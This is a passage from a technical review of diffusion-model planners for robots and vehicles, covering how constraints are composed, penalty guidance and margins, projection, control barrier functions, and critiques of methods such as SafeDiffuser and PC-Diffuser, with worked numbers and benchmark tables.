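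Their theoretical argument assumes that every feasible path is equally likely in the training data. The product of two such distributions is uniform over the paths that avoid both sets of obstacles. Counting the prior or a shared obstacle twice is therefore harmless, because squaring a uniform density leaves it uniform. But the training paths came from BIT*, a conventional search algorithm that favours short routes, so they were not uniformly distributed. The argument also covers only finished paths, while the sampler adds gradients at noisy ones. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theoretical argument does.

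*Compositional Diffusion-Based Continuous Constraint Solvers* (2023) had already used the same approach, training one diffusion model for each type of constraint on where objects may be placed and adding the models' energies. It reports that this generalises to problems with more constraints than the training problems had. *Compositional Diffusion Models for Powered Descent Trajectory Generation with Flexible Constraints* (2024) applies the approach to spacecraft landing under engine power. Five constraints have 31 possible combinations, so training on each constraint alone saves a lot of data. The paper notes that composition may be less accurate than training on every combination, and attributes most of the loss to the sampler. In Luo and colleagues' maze, composition lost about one point even without an MCMC correction.

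### Conflicting rewards

Constraints such as avoiding two obstacles usually leave plenty of acceptable paths. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, studied what happens when the gradients of several rewards point in different directions. They bound the squared Wasserstein distance between the distribution the sampler aims at and the one it produces. One of the three terms in their bound is proportional to

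G(G − 1) μ² (1 − cos φ)

where G is the number of rewards, μ is the length of each reward's gradient and cos φ is the average cosine of the angle between pairs of gradients. With the same lengths and angles, going from two rewards to six makes this term 15 times as large.

This is an upper limit on the error, and conflicting gradients don't always cause an error. For a Gaussian prior and linear rewards, gradients taken through an exact denoising network are correct whatever the angle between them, as the counterexample to Lee and Choi's proposition implies. The term is still positive in that case unless the gradients point the same way. The angle is therefore more useful as a warning of possible error than as a measure of its size.

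Yu and colleagues use it as such a sign. Their method works as follows at each sampling step:

1. Compute the gradient of each reward at the clean estimate.
2. Average the cosines between all pairs of gradients, and convert the result into a weight w between 0 and 1 that is larger when the gradients disagree.
3. Steer with (1 − w) times the usual approximate guidance plus w times the output of a trained guidance network.

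The network learns from guided samples to approximate the exact guide for the total reward. This fits the earlier finding that this exact guide avoids the error introduced by adding exact guides for the separate rewards.

On robot manipulation tasks, Yu and colleagues report that their method raised the success rate from 9% to 61% and reduced constraint violations by 78%. The 9% apparently comes from simply adding the reward gradients, which would make it the clearest evidence that this approach can fail. Their method is less flexible, however, because its guidance network depends on the total reward, so a new combination would probably require more training. The comparison also introduces the conflict weight and the trained network together, so the improvement can't be credited to conflict detection alone.

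When objectives have different priorities, the agent also has to explore a range of plans to avoid settling for a poor one, according to *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*.

Several targets are easier to combine when reaching any one of them is enough. *DynaGuide* (2025) uses a separate dynamics model to steer a robot policy towards a set of desired outcomes and away from a set of undesired ones. The policy carried out each of the target behaviours a fair share of the time. On these tasks, guidance did better than sampling approaches, including one that used the same dynamics model, and the paper attributes this to guidance's ability to find rare actions. But the targets are combined with "or", so the robot never has to satisfy two of them in one attempt. Ajay and colleagues' planner doesn't directly support "or" combinations.

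### Stitching segments is a different problem

Joining plan segments in time is also called composition, but it doesn't require any one stretch of a plan to satisfy several rewards. CompDiffuser, which Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025) presented in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, divides a long plan into overlapping segments and denoises each one using its neighbours' noisy states as input. Each segment has to agree with its neighbours only where they overlap. In the largest maze for a four-legged robot, the training paths covered at most four maze blocks and the test routes up to 30. CompDiffuser succeeded 65% of the time, against 20% for an earlier stitching method. The way segments exchange information affects the results. In *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026), a baseline that averages scores failed at almost all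 the robot tasks, and its images of future states were often blurry. CompDiffuser's success is evidence that a planner can build long routes from short recordings, but it doesn't show that a planner can trade speed against safety along one of those routes.

### What the successful cases share

The Decision Diffuser and the obstacle planner both gave the network familiar conditions and combined its outputs. The experiments tested whether this mattered. Adding gait labels together before they entered the network destroyed the gaits. Giving one model twice the usual number of obstacles lowered its success rate to 64.0%, while adding gradients kept the rate at 97.0%.

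In both cases, some plan could also satisfy all the conditions. The evidence that having such a plan matters is weaker, because Ajay and colleagues show incoherent plans for impossible combinations but don't measure how performance changes as a combination gets harder to satisfy.

The other shared features are plausible explanations that the experiments didn't isolate:

- **Pass-or-fail requirements.** A path can't make up for hitting one obstacle by staying far away from another. This avoids the trade-off that lets a plan with a high total reward fail one of its goals. Nobody in these studies ran the same task with both pass-or-fail conditions and graded rewards.
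- **Local effects.** An obstacle mainly affects the part of the path near it, so two obstacles often constrain different entries of the plan. This comes close to the independence that makes addition exact, but Luo and colleagues didn't vary how far apart the obstacles were.
- **Varied recordings.** Ajay and colleagues say that the data should show many ways of satisfying each condition, so that some of them are compatible with the other conditions. They didn't test this by removing variety from the data.
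- **Rejecting bad plans.** Luo and colleagues' planner could discard failed candidates. They measured the benefit of repairing paths only with the original number of obstacles, and didn't vary the number of candidates when they added more.

Speed and energy use in a walking robot have few of these features, since both are graded and depend on the same joints. High success rates with added obstacles are therefore poor evidence of how well a planner will balance two such rewards.

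## How often is a constraint violated when it is added as a penalty?

A finite penalty makes violations rarer but does not eliminate them. If 20% of a planner's unsteered plans break a constraint, subtracting 3 from the reward of every such plan leaves 1.2% of plans in violation, and subtracting 5 leaves 0.17%, even with exact sampling. Over 100 independent replans, the chance of at least one violating plan is 71% with a penalty of 3 and 15% with a penalty of 5. A robot can also violate the constraint while executing a plan that satisfies it.

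### What a finite penalty leaves

In the tilted distribution, a penalty λ multiplies the weight of each violating plan by e^(−λ). If a share v of the prior's plans violates the constraint, and the plans otherwise earn equal rewards, the share that still violates it is

v e^(−λ) / (1 − v + v e^(−λ))

The result depends heavily on v, which changes with the robot's surroundings.

| Unsteered plans that violate | Penalty 3, one plan | Penalty 3, 100 replans | Penalty 5, one plan | Penalty 5, 100 replans |
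|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 4.9% | 0.007% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 71% | 0.17% | 15% |
| 90% | 31% | over 99.9% | 5.7% | 99.7% |

Keeping the chance of at least one violation in 100 replans at 1% requires a penalty of 7.8 when v is 20% and 11.4 when v is 90%. Real violations tend to cluster because successive replans start from similar states. Clustering changes the chance of at least one violation but not the expected number, which is 1.2 in 100 plans when the penalty is 3 and v is 20%.

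An inexact guide can do much worse than an exact one when safe plans are rare. For example, when v is 90% and the penalty is 5, the earlier formula for two outcomes gives a violation rate of 37% with a squared-error guide, compared with 5.7% with an exact guide.

A penalty guarantees that a constraint is satisfied only in the limit of infinite weight. In *BridgeGuard*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) multiply the density of noisy driving plans by exp(−γℓ), where γ is the penalty's weight and ℓ is zero for safe plans and positive for all others. Their proof that the final plan is safe with probability one requires γ to grow without bound as the noise disappears. It also assumes continuous time and a gradient that stays strong enough wherever the violation is large. Their planner uses a finite γ and a learned ℓ, and they state that the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

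### Replacing a yes-or-no rule with a distance

A penalty of 5 for hitting an obstacle jumps from 0 to 5 at the obstacle's boundary and is constant on either side, so its gradient is zero whether a path just clips a corner or runs through the middle of a wall. A network trained on noisy plans to predict the penalty can smooth out this jump, but its gradient is only as good as its predictions. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on several tasks, the cost predicted by such a network had a low and unstable correlation with the true cost.

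The usual substitute is the signed distance d, which is positive outside an obstacle, zero on its surface and negative inside. Its gradient has length one. The gradient points in the direction in which d increases fastest, as *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) explains. A penalty of max(0, −d) therefore pushes a point inside the obstacle towards the nearest surface.

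Other distance functions can push in a less useful way. Qiu and colleagues describe a vehicle of half-length a and half-width b by

Γ = (x/a)⁸ + (y/b)⁸ − 1

and use max(0, arctan(−Γ)) as the distance. The eighth powers give the shape the near-rectangular outline of a car, but they also make the penalty almost flat inside. On the car's long axis, the gradient halfway to the centre is about 255 times weaker than at the bumper. A path through the middle of the car gets almost no push.

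Even a penalty based on an exact signed distance can fail if the planner checks only the waypoints. Suppose a path crosses a thick wall at right angles. The penalty pushes waypoints in the first half of the wall back and those in the second half forward. Once all the waypoints are outside the wall, the penalty is zero, but the path between them still crosses it.

*EDMP*, a planner for a seven-jointed robot arm by Saha, Mandadi and colleagues (2023), addresses this with a swept-volume cost. It draws a box around each part of the arm's positions at two consecutive waypoints and penalises the overlap between this box and the obstacles. Their simpler cost penalises only the overlap at each waypoint. (As printed, their overlap formula is also positive for boxes that don't touch, so an implementation has to check for contact first.)

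The obstacle's shape also affects the direction of the push. Suppose the arm overlaps a thin shelf by 2 cm vertically, 20 cm in depth and 10 cm in width. Moving the arm up by 1 cm removes 200 cm³ of overlap, while pulling it out by 1 cm removes only 20 cm³. The gradient therefore points mostly upward, which is the wrong direction if the arm has to reach around the shelf. Saha and colleagues thicken thin obstacles early in sampling. If thickening increases the vertical overlap to 20 cm, pulling the arm out removes as much volume as moving it up, so the arm is more likely to retract.

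No single cost worked best everywhere, so the planner ran twelve in parallel and kept the path with the smallest swept volume. On 100 test scenes, the twelve costs averaged 79.3% success individually and reached 89.3% together. The baseline is the average success rate of the individual costs, not the rate of the best one, so part of the gain may come from having more candidates.

### How much margin to leave

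Suppose that moving 1 cm closer to an obstacle raises the reward by g, and that each centimetre of depth inside the obstacle adds a penalty of w, with w greater than g. If the prior is flat near the surface and the obstacle is thick, an exact sampler places a fraction g/w of its paths inside the obstacle. When the penalty is ten times as steep as the reward, 10% of paths still collide, and doubling the penalty only reduces this to 5%.

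A margin is far more effective. If the penalty starts at a distance δ outside the surface, the share of paths inside becomes

(g/w) exp(−(w − g)δ)

With g = 1, w = 10 and a margin of half a centimetre, this is 0.11%. A squared penalty, max(0, δ − d)², pushes more gently near the edge of the margin. *Kinematic Kitbashing* (2025), which assembles moving objects from parts, uses this form with no margin by default. If a planner did the same and a reward pulled towards the obstacle, its most likely path would pass slightly inside the obstacle, because the penalty's push is zero at the surface.

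Nikken, Botteghi and colleagues (2024) observed the effect of a margin on a real robot arm in *Denoising Diffusion Planner*. They trained a planner only on random straight lines, some of which ran through the obstacles, so any collision avoidance had to come from steering. One version used no gradient and instead conditioned the planner on a return that counted only collisions. Its paths stayed close to the obstacles, and in simulation many of them cut the obstacles' corners slightly. A second version also penalised closeness, by exp(−46d) at distance d from an obstacle, and its paths kept further away.

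With two obstacles, the second version was too cautious and often stayed in place instead of crossing to the other side. Adding the gradient of the distance to the goal fixed this. A gradient-only version, whose collision penalty had no margin, sometimes collided because the pull towards the goal moved the path into the obstacle. These results are mostly qualitative, but they agree with the formula. Any fixed margin involves the same trade-off. For example, with a 6 cm margin on both sides of a 10 cm gap, every route through the gap is penalized.

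### When the reward favours unsafe plans

The calculation so far assumes that safe and unsafe plans earn the same reward. Unsafe plans often earn more, for example by driving faster or cutting a corner. If they earn 3 more, a penalty of 5 has the same effect as a penalty of 2, and the share of plans that violate the constraint rises from 0.17% to 3.3%. Doubling the weight on the reward but not on the penalty then gives unsafe plans a net bonus of 1, and 40% of plans violate the constraint, twice as many as without steering.

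Nikken and colleagues found cost guidance very sensitive to the weights on reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, so the two have to be tuned together. Increasing the weight on safety can also reduce success. *Diffusion-based Generation, Optimization, and Planning in 3D Scenes* (2023) tests a range of guide scales, probably for robot-hand grasps rather than plans. With 100 denoising steps, guidance reduced the collision depth from 19.1 to 14.6 mm, but all three measures of success fell by 3 to 5 percentage points.

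### Conditioning on the cost limit

Chen and colleagues use different mechanisms for safety and reward. Their planner, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), aims at the distribution

p(τ) · 1[C(τ) ≤ l] · exp(λR(τ))

where C is the plan's total cost, l is the cost limit, R is its reward and λ is now the guide scale for the reward. The middle factor is 1 for plans within the limit and 0 for all others, so an exact sampler would never exceed the limit. SDGD approximates this target as follows:

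1. Calculate the total cost of each recorded trajectory, and train the diffusion model to generate plans for a given cost limit.
2. Train a return predictor on altered rewards. Any trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps, which the agent would execute before replanning, receives a penalty large enough to rank it below every trajectory that doesn't.
3. At each denoising step, use classifier-free guidance to strengthen the effect of the cost limit, then add the gradient of the return predictor.

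The altered rewards are needed because recordings with high returns often have high costs too, so a predictor trained on the original rewards would steer the planner towards both. Without the alteration, stronger reward guidance pushed the cost above the limit. The gradient therefore still gives the planner some safety information, but not the cost limit.

Chen and colleagues tested SDGD on 38 simulated tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning with safety costs. They set the limit at 10 and divided each cost by it, so a value above 1 exceeds the limit. SDGD stayed within the limit on 36 tasks and exceeded it on the other two, at 2.74 and 4.56. Its average cost was 0.70 and its average normalised reward 0.33. TREBI, a diffusion planner that steers with a cost predictor's gradient, averaged a cost of 1.94 and a reward of 0.28. They report that TREBI met the limit on 15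 tasks, but it did so on only 14 according to the costs they list.

A task counts as safe here if its average cost over 60 episodes is within the limit. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost before scaling, an average of 0.70 means seven unsafe steps per episode. Some episodes may exceed the limit even on a safe task, so the 5% of tasks that failed is not the chance that an episode exceeds it. Low cost can also come with low reward. On a walking task with a speed limit, SDGD earned a reward of 0.09 at a cost of 0.98, while CAPS, which switches between trained policies, earned 0.80 at a cost of 0.01.

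Chen and colleagues also swapped the two roles, using the gradient for cost and the condition for reward. This version exceeded the limit on all five tasks they tried, with costs from 1.11 to 9.38. The result supports their view that a gradient is a poor way to enforce a cost limit, although the swap changes both mechanisms at once.

Separating the roles makes tuning easier but does not remove the conflict. The table shows reward and cost in a driving simulator, where w is the strength of the cost condition.

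| Reward guide scale | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01 | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.40 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.41 / 0.11 |
| λ = 0.02 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.36 | 0.43 / 0.30 | 0.43 / 0.16 |
| λ = 0.04 | 0.49 / 0.78 | 0.44 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.18 |
| λ = 0.08 | 0.51 / 1.84 | 0.46 / 0.87 | 0.45 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.21 |

Fifteen of the sixteen settings stay within the limit. With a weak condition, a stronger reward gradient increases the reward, but the cost also rises rapidly. With the strongest condition, a stronger gradient reduces the reward, while the cost stays low.

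### Fixed states that do not connect

Inpainting sets a fixed state to exactly its required value, but the neighbouring states may not connect to it. Nikken and colleagues found a persistent gap between the fixed goal and the state before it. Doubling the plan's length from 128 to 256 steps hardly reduced the gap.

One cause is probably a mismatch with training. If every entry carried noise during training, the network treats the clean goal value c as a noisy one. For a goal coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, the network's estimate at aᵢ = 0.1 is only 0.1c. The rough shape of the plan therefore forms while the goal has little influence. If five consecutive entries hold the goal and the network has learned that they always agree, the estimate rises to 0.48c. This fits the results of Nikken and colleagues, who repeated the goal at the end of the plan. The gap shrank with two copies and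 again with five, but ten brought no further improvement.

Training with the fixed states in place is a more direct remedy. Without such training, Saha and colleagues measured a distance of 0.65 from the fixed start to the next waypoint, nearly six times the average step. With it, the distance was 0.03, about half the average step. Balim and colleagues instead gave the network the start state as a separate input, which raised their average score on Hopper from 95.6 to 99.7.

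Intermediate states are harder to hold fixed, because most planners train on plans that are fixed only at the ends. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* shows examples in which forcing a maze path through an extra point produced a detour or an infeasible route. Joining separate pieces of a plan causes similar problems. *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (2025) reports that denoising again where the pieces meet made the motion there much more consistent with the dynamics.

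### Safe plans that fail in execution

Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, measured safety in the plan and after execution. They placed a circular unsafe region of radius 1 near a narrow corner of a large maze and ran each planner on the same 100 start-goal pairs. The planned margin in the table is the smallest distance between any planned state and the region, and it is negative when a planned state lies inside the region.

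| Planner | Reached the goal safely | Hit a wall | Entered the region | Planned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, unsteered | 52% | 26% | 21% | −0.92 |
| Classifier guidance | 52% | 26% | 21% | −0.92 |
| SafeDiffuser | 36% | 40% | 23% | +0.01 |
| Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser | 98% | 2% | 0% | +0.77 |

SafeDiffuser corrects the states during denoising so that they stay outside the region. The planned states did stay outside, but the agent still entered the region in 23% of runs, about as often as with unsteered plans. The agent also hit walls in 40% of runs, compared with 26% for unsteered plans. In one plotted example, SafeDiffuser's path crosses the region, probably because two consecutive states lie on opposite sides of it. An agent that can't jump between those states has to go through the region or leave the plan.

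Classifier guidance matched the unsteered planner on every outcome, so the penalty was probably too weak to matter. Yang and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, and this result is weak evidence of how a well-tuned penalty would perform. On Walker2d, where the constraint was a height limit, classifier guidance improved the planned margin from −7.4 to −0.3, but on Hopper the margin worsened from −1.6 to −1.8.

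Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to "manifold rupture", in which a safety correction pushes the plan off the data manifold. They prove that a denoising step increases the plan's expected squared distance from the manifold if the outward part of the correction exceeds the learned score's greatest possible pull by a large enough margin. In their maze, the active correction was typically 78.7 times as large as the score, and sometimes more than 4,000 times as large. These ratios compare total lengths rather than the outward part. The proof also assumes one bound on the score at all noise levels, but the pull towards a thin manifold normally strengthens as the noise falls, so a later step may undo the damage. The extra wall collisions are better evidence that the corrections made plans harder to follow.

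Their own planner, the Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser, enforces the constraint before denoising begins:

1. Group the recorded states into clusters, and link two clusters if a recording goes from one to the other within a set number of steps.
2. Delete the clusters whose representative states are unsafe.
3. Find the cheapest route from start to goal through the remaining clusters, counting both distance and how rarely the recordings make each transition.
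4. Use diffusion to generate a short segment between each pair of neighbouring clusters on the route, with both ends fixed by inpainting.

The route already avoids the region, so the safety correction never conflicts with the denoiser. When the search didn't account for how rare the transitions were, success fell from 98% to 80%, so following recorded transitions matters as much as avoiding the circle. Wall collisions also dropped from 26% to 2%, which suggests that much of the gain comes from better routes in general. Yang and colleagues didn't test the graph with the unsafe clusters left in, which would have separated the two effects. Success ranged from 85% to 98% depending on one training setting, and the 98% comes from the best value.

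The clearest case of a safe plan that can't be executed comes from a test of the short segments on Walker2d, in which straight lines and smooth curves replaced the diffusion segments between the same states. The curves satisfied the height limit at every planned state, with a larger margin than the diffusion segments (up to 0.46, against 0.30), but the robot couldn't walk along them. The best curve scored 0.024, while the diffusion segments scored 0.496.

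## Can projection or barrier functions guarantee that a plan is safe?

Projection and control barrier functions can guarantee that every state in a plan satisfies a constraint, which a finite penalty cannot do. They guarantee safe motion only if the planner's model of the robot is right, the robot can carry out every correction, and nearby objects move as predicted. The published planners assume at least one of these conditions instead of ensuring it. In tests that measured both plans and execution, robots still violated constraints when carrying out plans that had no violations.

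### What a guarantee can cover

Ku and Lyu (2026) ask in *PC-Diffuser* whether a safety method should certify the series of noisy plans that the sampler passes through, the waypoints of the finished plan, or the motion that the vehicle executes. The last plan in the series is the finished plan, so a constraint that holds at every denoising step also holds at the waypoints. For the motion to be safe, the path between waypoints must also be safe, and the vehicle must be able to follow it.

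### Projection at each denoising step

Projection moves a plan τ to the nearest plan x in an allowed set C:

Π(τ) = argmin ‖x − τ‖² over all x in C

The sampler takes an ordinary denoising step, projects the result and continues from there. If every projection is exact, the waypoints of the finished plan satisfy the constraint.

The guarantee covers only what C describes. If C constrains only the waypoints, the path between them can still cross an obstacle, as with a penalty on waypoints, and the correction can require an impossible speed. Suppose C keeps each waypoint outside a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m, and two waypoints 0.1 seconds apart lie at −0.1 m and 0.6 m, measured from the obstacle's centre along a line through it. Projection moves them to −1 m and 1 m, so the path between them still crosses the obstacle, and the planned speed rises from 7 to 20 m/s. An engineer can add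 the dynamics and the path between waypoints to C, but each projection then becomes a harder optimisation problem.

Projection also changes which safe plans the sampler picks. Ideally, it would sample from the prior restricted to safe plans. If the prior is a standard Gaussian in the plane and the constraint excludes a disc of radius 1 around the Gaussian's mean, projecting finished samples puts 39% of them exactly on the edge of the disc, where the ideal distribution puts none. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows the same crowding when projection is applied at every step. A plan that runs along the edge has no margin for tracking error.

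### How a control barrier function works

A control barrier function B gives each state a number that is non-negative when the state is safe, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The method then limits how fast this number may fall:

dB/dt ≥ −γB

where γ is a positive rate. The robot can approach an obstacle quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets closer. If the inequality always holds and B starts at B₀ ≥ 0, B never falls below B₀e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative. For a plan with separate time steps, the condition is

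B(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) B(s_t), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

With γ = 0.5, the plan can use up at most half of its remaining margin in one step. With γ = 1, it only has to keep the next state safe, so it need not slow down in advance.

A safety filter enforces the inequality by looking for the action a closest to the action a′ that the planner wants:

minimise ‖a − a′‖² subject to dB/dt ≥ −γB

For many robot models, dB/dt is linear in the action, which makes this a quadratic program that standard software solves reliably. With a single constraint and no action limits, a formula gives the solution, and Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026) use it in *Latent Barrier Steering*. The formula leaves the action unchanged if the inequality holds, and otherwise makes the smallest change that restores it. Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall, γ is 0.5 per second and the planner proposes a speed of 8 m/s. The inequality allows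 at most 0.5 × 10 = 5 m/s, so the filter returns 5 m/s. At 4 m from the wall, the limit is 2 m/s.

The guarantee holds only if the robot starts in a safe state, the model gives the correct dB/dt, and, in every state it reaches, the robot can perform an action that satisfies the inequality. The last condition is usually the hardest to prove.

### SafeDiffuser: barriers over denoising steps

SafeDiffuser (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies barrier functions to the sampler instead of the robot. It treats the noisy plan as the state and the change made by a denoising step as the action. At each step, a quadratic program finds the smallest alteration to that change that satisfies the barrier inequality.

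Sampling starts from noise, so some waypoints usually begin inside obstacles. The inequality above would only bring them closer to the boundary without ensuring that they reach it, so the sampler needs a rule that gets them out in finite time. One such rule makes B, when negative, increase at a rate of at least κ|B|^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. A waypoint that starts at B = −1 then becomes safe within 1/(κ(1 − ρ)) units of sampling time, which is one unit for κ = 2 and ρ = 0.5.

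Hard corrections to noisy plans can trap a waypoint beside an obstacle, because the denoiser can't move it to a better place without breaking the constraint. SafeDiffuser has three variants (robust-safe, relaxed-safe and time-varying-safe) that schedule the constraint differently to reduce this problem.

Ku and Lyu object that denoising steps are not moments in the plan's execution. SafeDiffuser's inequality limits how a waypoint changes from one denoising step to the next, but not how the robot moves from that waypoint to the following one. The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the guarantee for the waypoints themselves.

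Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on Hopper, with a limit on how fast the thigh joint may turn. SafeDiffuser's plans never exceeded the limit, but the executed motion did, by a total of 1.13, compared with 2.61 for unsteered Diffuser. This is consistent with the earlier maze test, in which SafeDiffuser's agent entered the unsafe region about as often as an unsteered one.

Even the waypoint guarantee can fail in practice. *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors* (Liu, Sun and Zhang, 2026) tests all three SafeDiffuser variants in a medium-sized maze. On average, the worst point of each path was 5 to 13 cm inside a wall, whereas unsteered paths stayed 20 cm clear. On Hopper with a height limit, SafeDiffuser had a violation rate of 12.4%, compared with 6.8% for Diffuser. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found no violations in SafeDiffuser's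 plans for mazes with added obstacles. Both teams tested SafeDiffuser as a baseline for their own methods, under different constraints. A constraint enforced exactly at the last step would rule out waypoints inside walls, so relaxation, finite step sizes or the implementation must have broken the guarantee in Liu and colleagues' test.

### Constrained Diffusers: constraints on the distribution

Zhang and colleagues look for the distribution closest to the prior, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose plans satisfy

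E[g(τ)] ≤ 0

where g is positive for a plan that violates the constraint. This is a weak requirement, because safe plans can offset unsafe ones. If half the plans have g = −1 and half have g = 1, the average is zero. To forbid every violation, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing g with max(0, g). They then offer g/(1 + e^(−g)) as a smooth approximation, but this is negative for safe plans and brings the offsetting back. It equals −0.27 at g = −1 and 0.73 at g = 1, so about 27% of plans could violate the constraint by 1 if all the others had g = −1.

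They test three ways to sample under a constraint:

- **Projection** works as described above.
- **The primal-dual method** steers with the gradient −λ∇g. It raises λ while the average of g is positive and lowers it, but never below zero, when the average is negative. It is a penalty with a weight that adjusts itself during sampling.
- **The augmented Lagrangian method** adds a squared penalty whose weight grows at every denoising step.

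Only projection guarantees safe waypoints after a finite number of steps. For the other two methods, Zhang and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal distribution as the number of steps goes to infinity. They also treat a denoising step as a Langevin step, although these differ, as described earlier.

To connect the plan to the robot's motion, the method applies the discrete barrier inequality between consecutive planned states. An inverse dynamics model then computes the first action, which the robot executes before planning again. The method assumes that an inverse dynamics model exists and that the inputs have no limits. If the model were also exact, the robot would reach each planned state and stay safe at every time step. But motors have a maximum torque, so a plan can require a stop that the motor can't produce. The inverse dynamics model may also output a wrong action when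 a correction has pushed the plan away from the recorded transitions.

The table gives the total amount by which joint speeds exceeded their limits, in the plans and in execution. All methods except Diffuser used the barrier inequality. The times are for Hopper.

| Method | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed | Time per denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
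| Diffuser | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 | 0.003 s |
| SafeDiffuser | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.93 s |
| Projection | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.93 s |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.003 s |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.003 s |

On Swimmer, a simulated body that swims by bending its joints, the two methods with perfect plans had many more violations during execution than the two with slightly imperfect plans. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gentler methods keep plans closer to expert behaviour, where the inverse dynamics model is more accurate. On Hopper the order is reversed, but the differences are about as large as the reported spread.

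The barrier inequality itself helps reduce violations. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain limit on each state, SafeDiffuser's executed violations on Hopper rose from 0.28 to the 1.13 given above. In a third task, a rolling ball had to avoid a moving obstacle with an unknown future path. Diffuser broke the constraint 37.7% of the time, projection 25.8%, SafeDiffuser 21.9%, and the other two methods about 2%.

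### PC-Diffuser: correcting a simulated drive

PC-Diffuser tries to certify the motion of a car. At every denoising step, it corrects the plan by simulating how the car would drive it:

1. Compute the clean estimate of the plan, together with the predicted paths of nearby vehicles.
2. List every vehicle that comes too close to the planned path, and keep it on the list for the remaining denoising steps.
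3. Use a tracking controller to find the steering and acceleration that would follow the waypoints.
4. Keep the steering, and choose the speed closest to the controller's that satisfies the barrier inequality for every listed vehicle.
5. Move the simulated car forward one time step and repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the plan.
6. Add noise to the resulting drive and pass it to the next denoising step.

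Changing only the speed keeps the car on its planned path, so a correction can't make it swerve into another lane. The barrier function treats each vehicle as a line segment along its length and measures the distance between segments, minus a margin. Circles drawn around two cars, each 4.8 m long and 1.9 m wide, would overlap whenever the cars drove side by side in lanes 3.5 m apart. The segments would still be 3.5 m apart, which leaves 1.6 m after subtracting half of each car's width.

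### Does the feasibility theorem hold in traffic?

Ku and Lyu state in Theorem 1 that whenever the car is safe, some speed satisfies the inequality. With the steering fixed, they write dB/dt = c·v, where v is the car's speed and c depends on its position, heading and steering relative to the other vehicle, so the inequality becomes c·v ≥ −γB (they allow a more general function of B on the right). If c is positive or zero, any speed works. If c is negative, v = 0 works because it makes the left side zero and B isn't negative.

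The derivative leaves out the other vehicle's motion. The full version is

dB/dt = c·v + w

where w is the change in distance caused by the other vehicle. Suppose an oncoming car is 5 m away and travelling at 10 m/s, with γ = 1 per second, so that c = −1 and w = −10. The printed inequality lets the planner's car drive towards it at 5 m/s. The full inequality requires −v − 10 ≥ −5, which no forward speed satisfies, and neither does standing still. The theorem therefore holds for stationary obstacles only, and the same goes for the corollary that the car never leaves the safe set.

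The missing term can also make the filter too strict. If two cars travel 10 m apart at 20 m/s, the gap isn't changing, but the printed inequality limits the following car to 10 m/s. PC-Diffuser updates the other vehicles' predicted positions at each step of the simulated drive, so the filter can react once a gap has shrunk. It doesn't account for how fast the gap is closing.

The proof also assumes the car can stop within one time step. The algorithm calculates acceleration by dividing the change in speed by the length of the time step. Stopping from 10 m/s in 0.1 seconds requires a deceleration of 100 m/s², more than ten times what ordinary brakes can deliver. An earlier formula in the paper restricts acceleration to an admissible range, but the version the algorithm solves omits this limit. As printed, the algorithm also moves the car forward at its old speed, so each correction takes effect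 one step late.

The proof could include a braking limit for a stationary obstacle straight ahead. A car that follows the limit v = γB exactly has to brake at a rate of γv. If its brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s² and its top speed is 20 m/s, γ can be at most 0.4 per second, and the car has to start slowing 50 m before the obstacle. This repair fails if another vehicle appears less than 50 m ahead.

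Ku and Lyu's measurements suggest that the inequality can't always be met. They plot how often the filter uses slack, which lets it break the inequality, although the optimisation problem printed in the paper includes no slack. The filter would never need slack if the theorem covered every situation that arose.

### The scenes where the base planner collided

Ku and Lyu tested their method on nuPlan, a driving benchmark whose simulated traffic reacts to the planner's car. They ran an existing diffusion planner on Val14, one of nuPlan's standard sets of scenes, and kept the 68 scenes in which it collided, so its collision rate on this selection is 100% by construction. The composite score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to zero or half for serious faults such as causing a collision.

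| Method | Collision rate | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Base planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Classifier guidance | 74.29% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, three variants | 78.57% to 88.57% | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Predictive controller with barrier constraints | 79.29% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser without the tracking controller | 21.32% | 0.30 |
| PC-Diffuser, one correction at the end | 16.91% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.29% | 0.59 |

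PC-Diffuser's 10.29% corresponds to 7 collisions in 68 scenes. The selection exaggerates the improvement over the base planner, because any change to the planner would probably avoid some of these particular collisions. Rerunning the base planner with different random noise would show how many. The comparison with the baselines is fairer, since they were subject to the same kind of selection, although their percentages fit 70 scenes rather than 68. That discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap of more than 60 percentage points.

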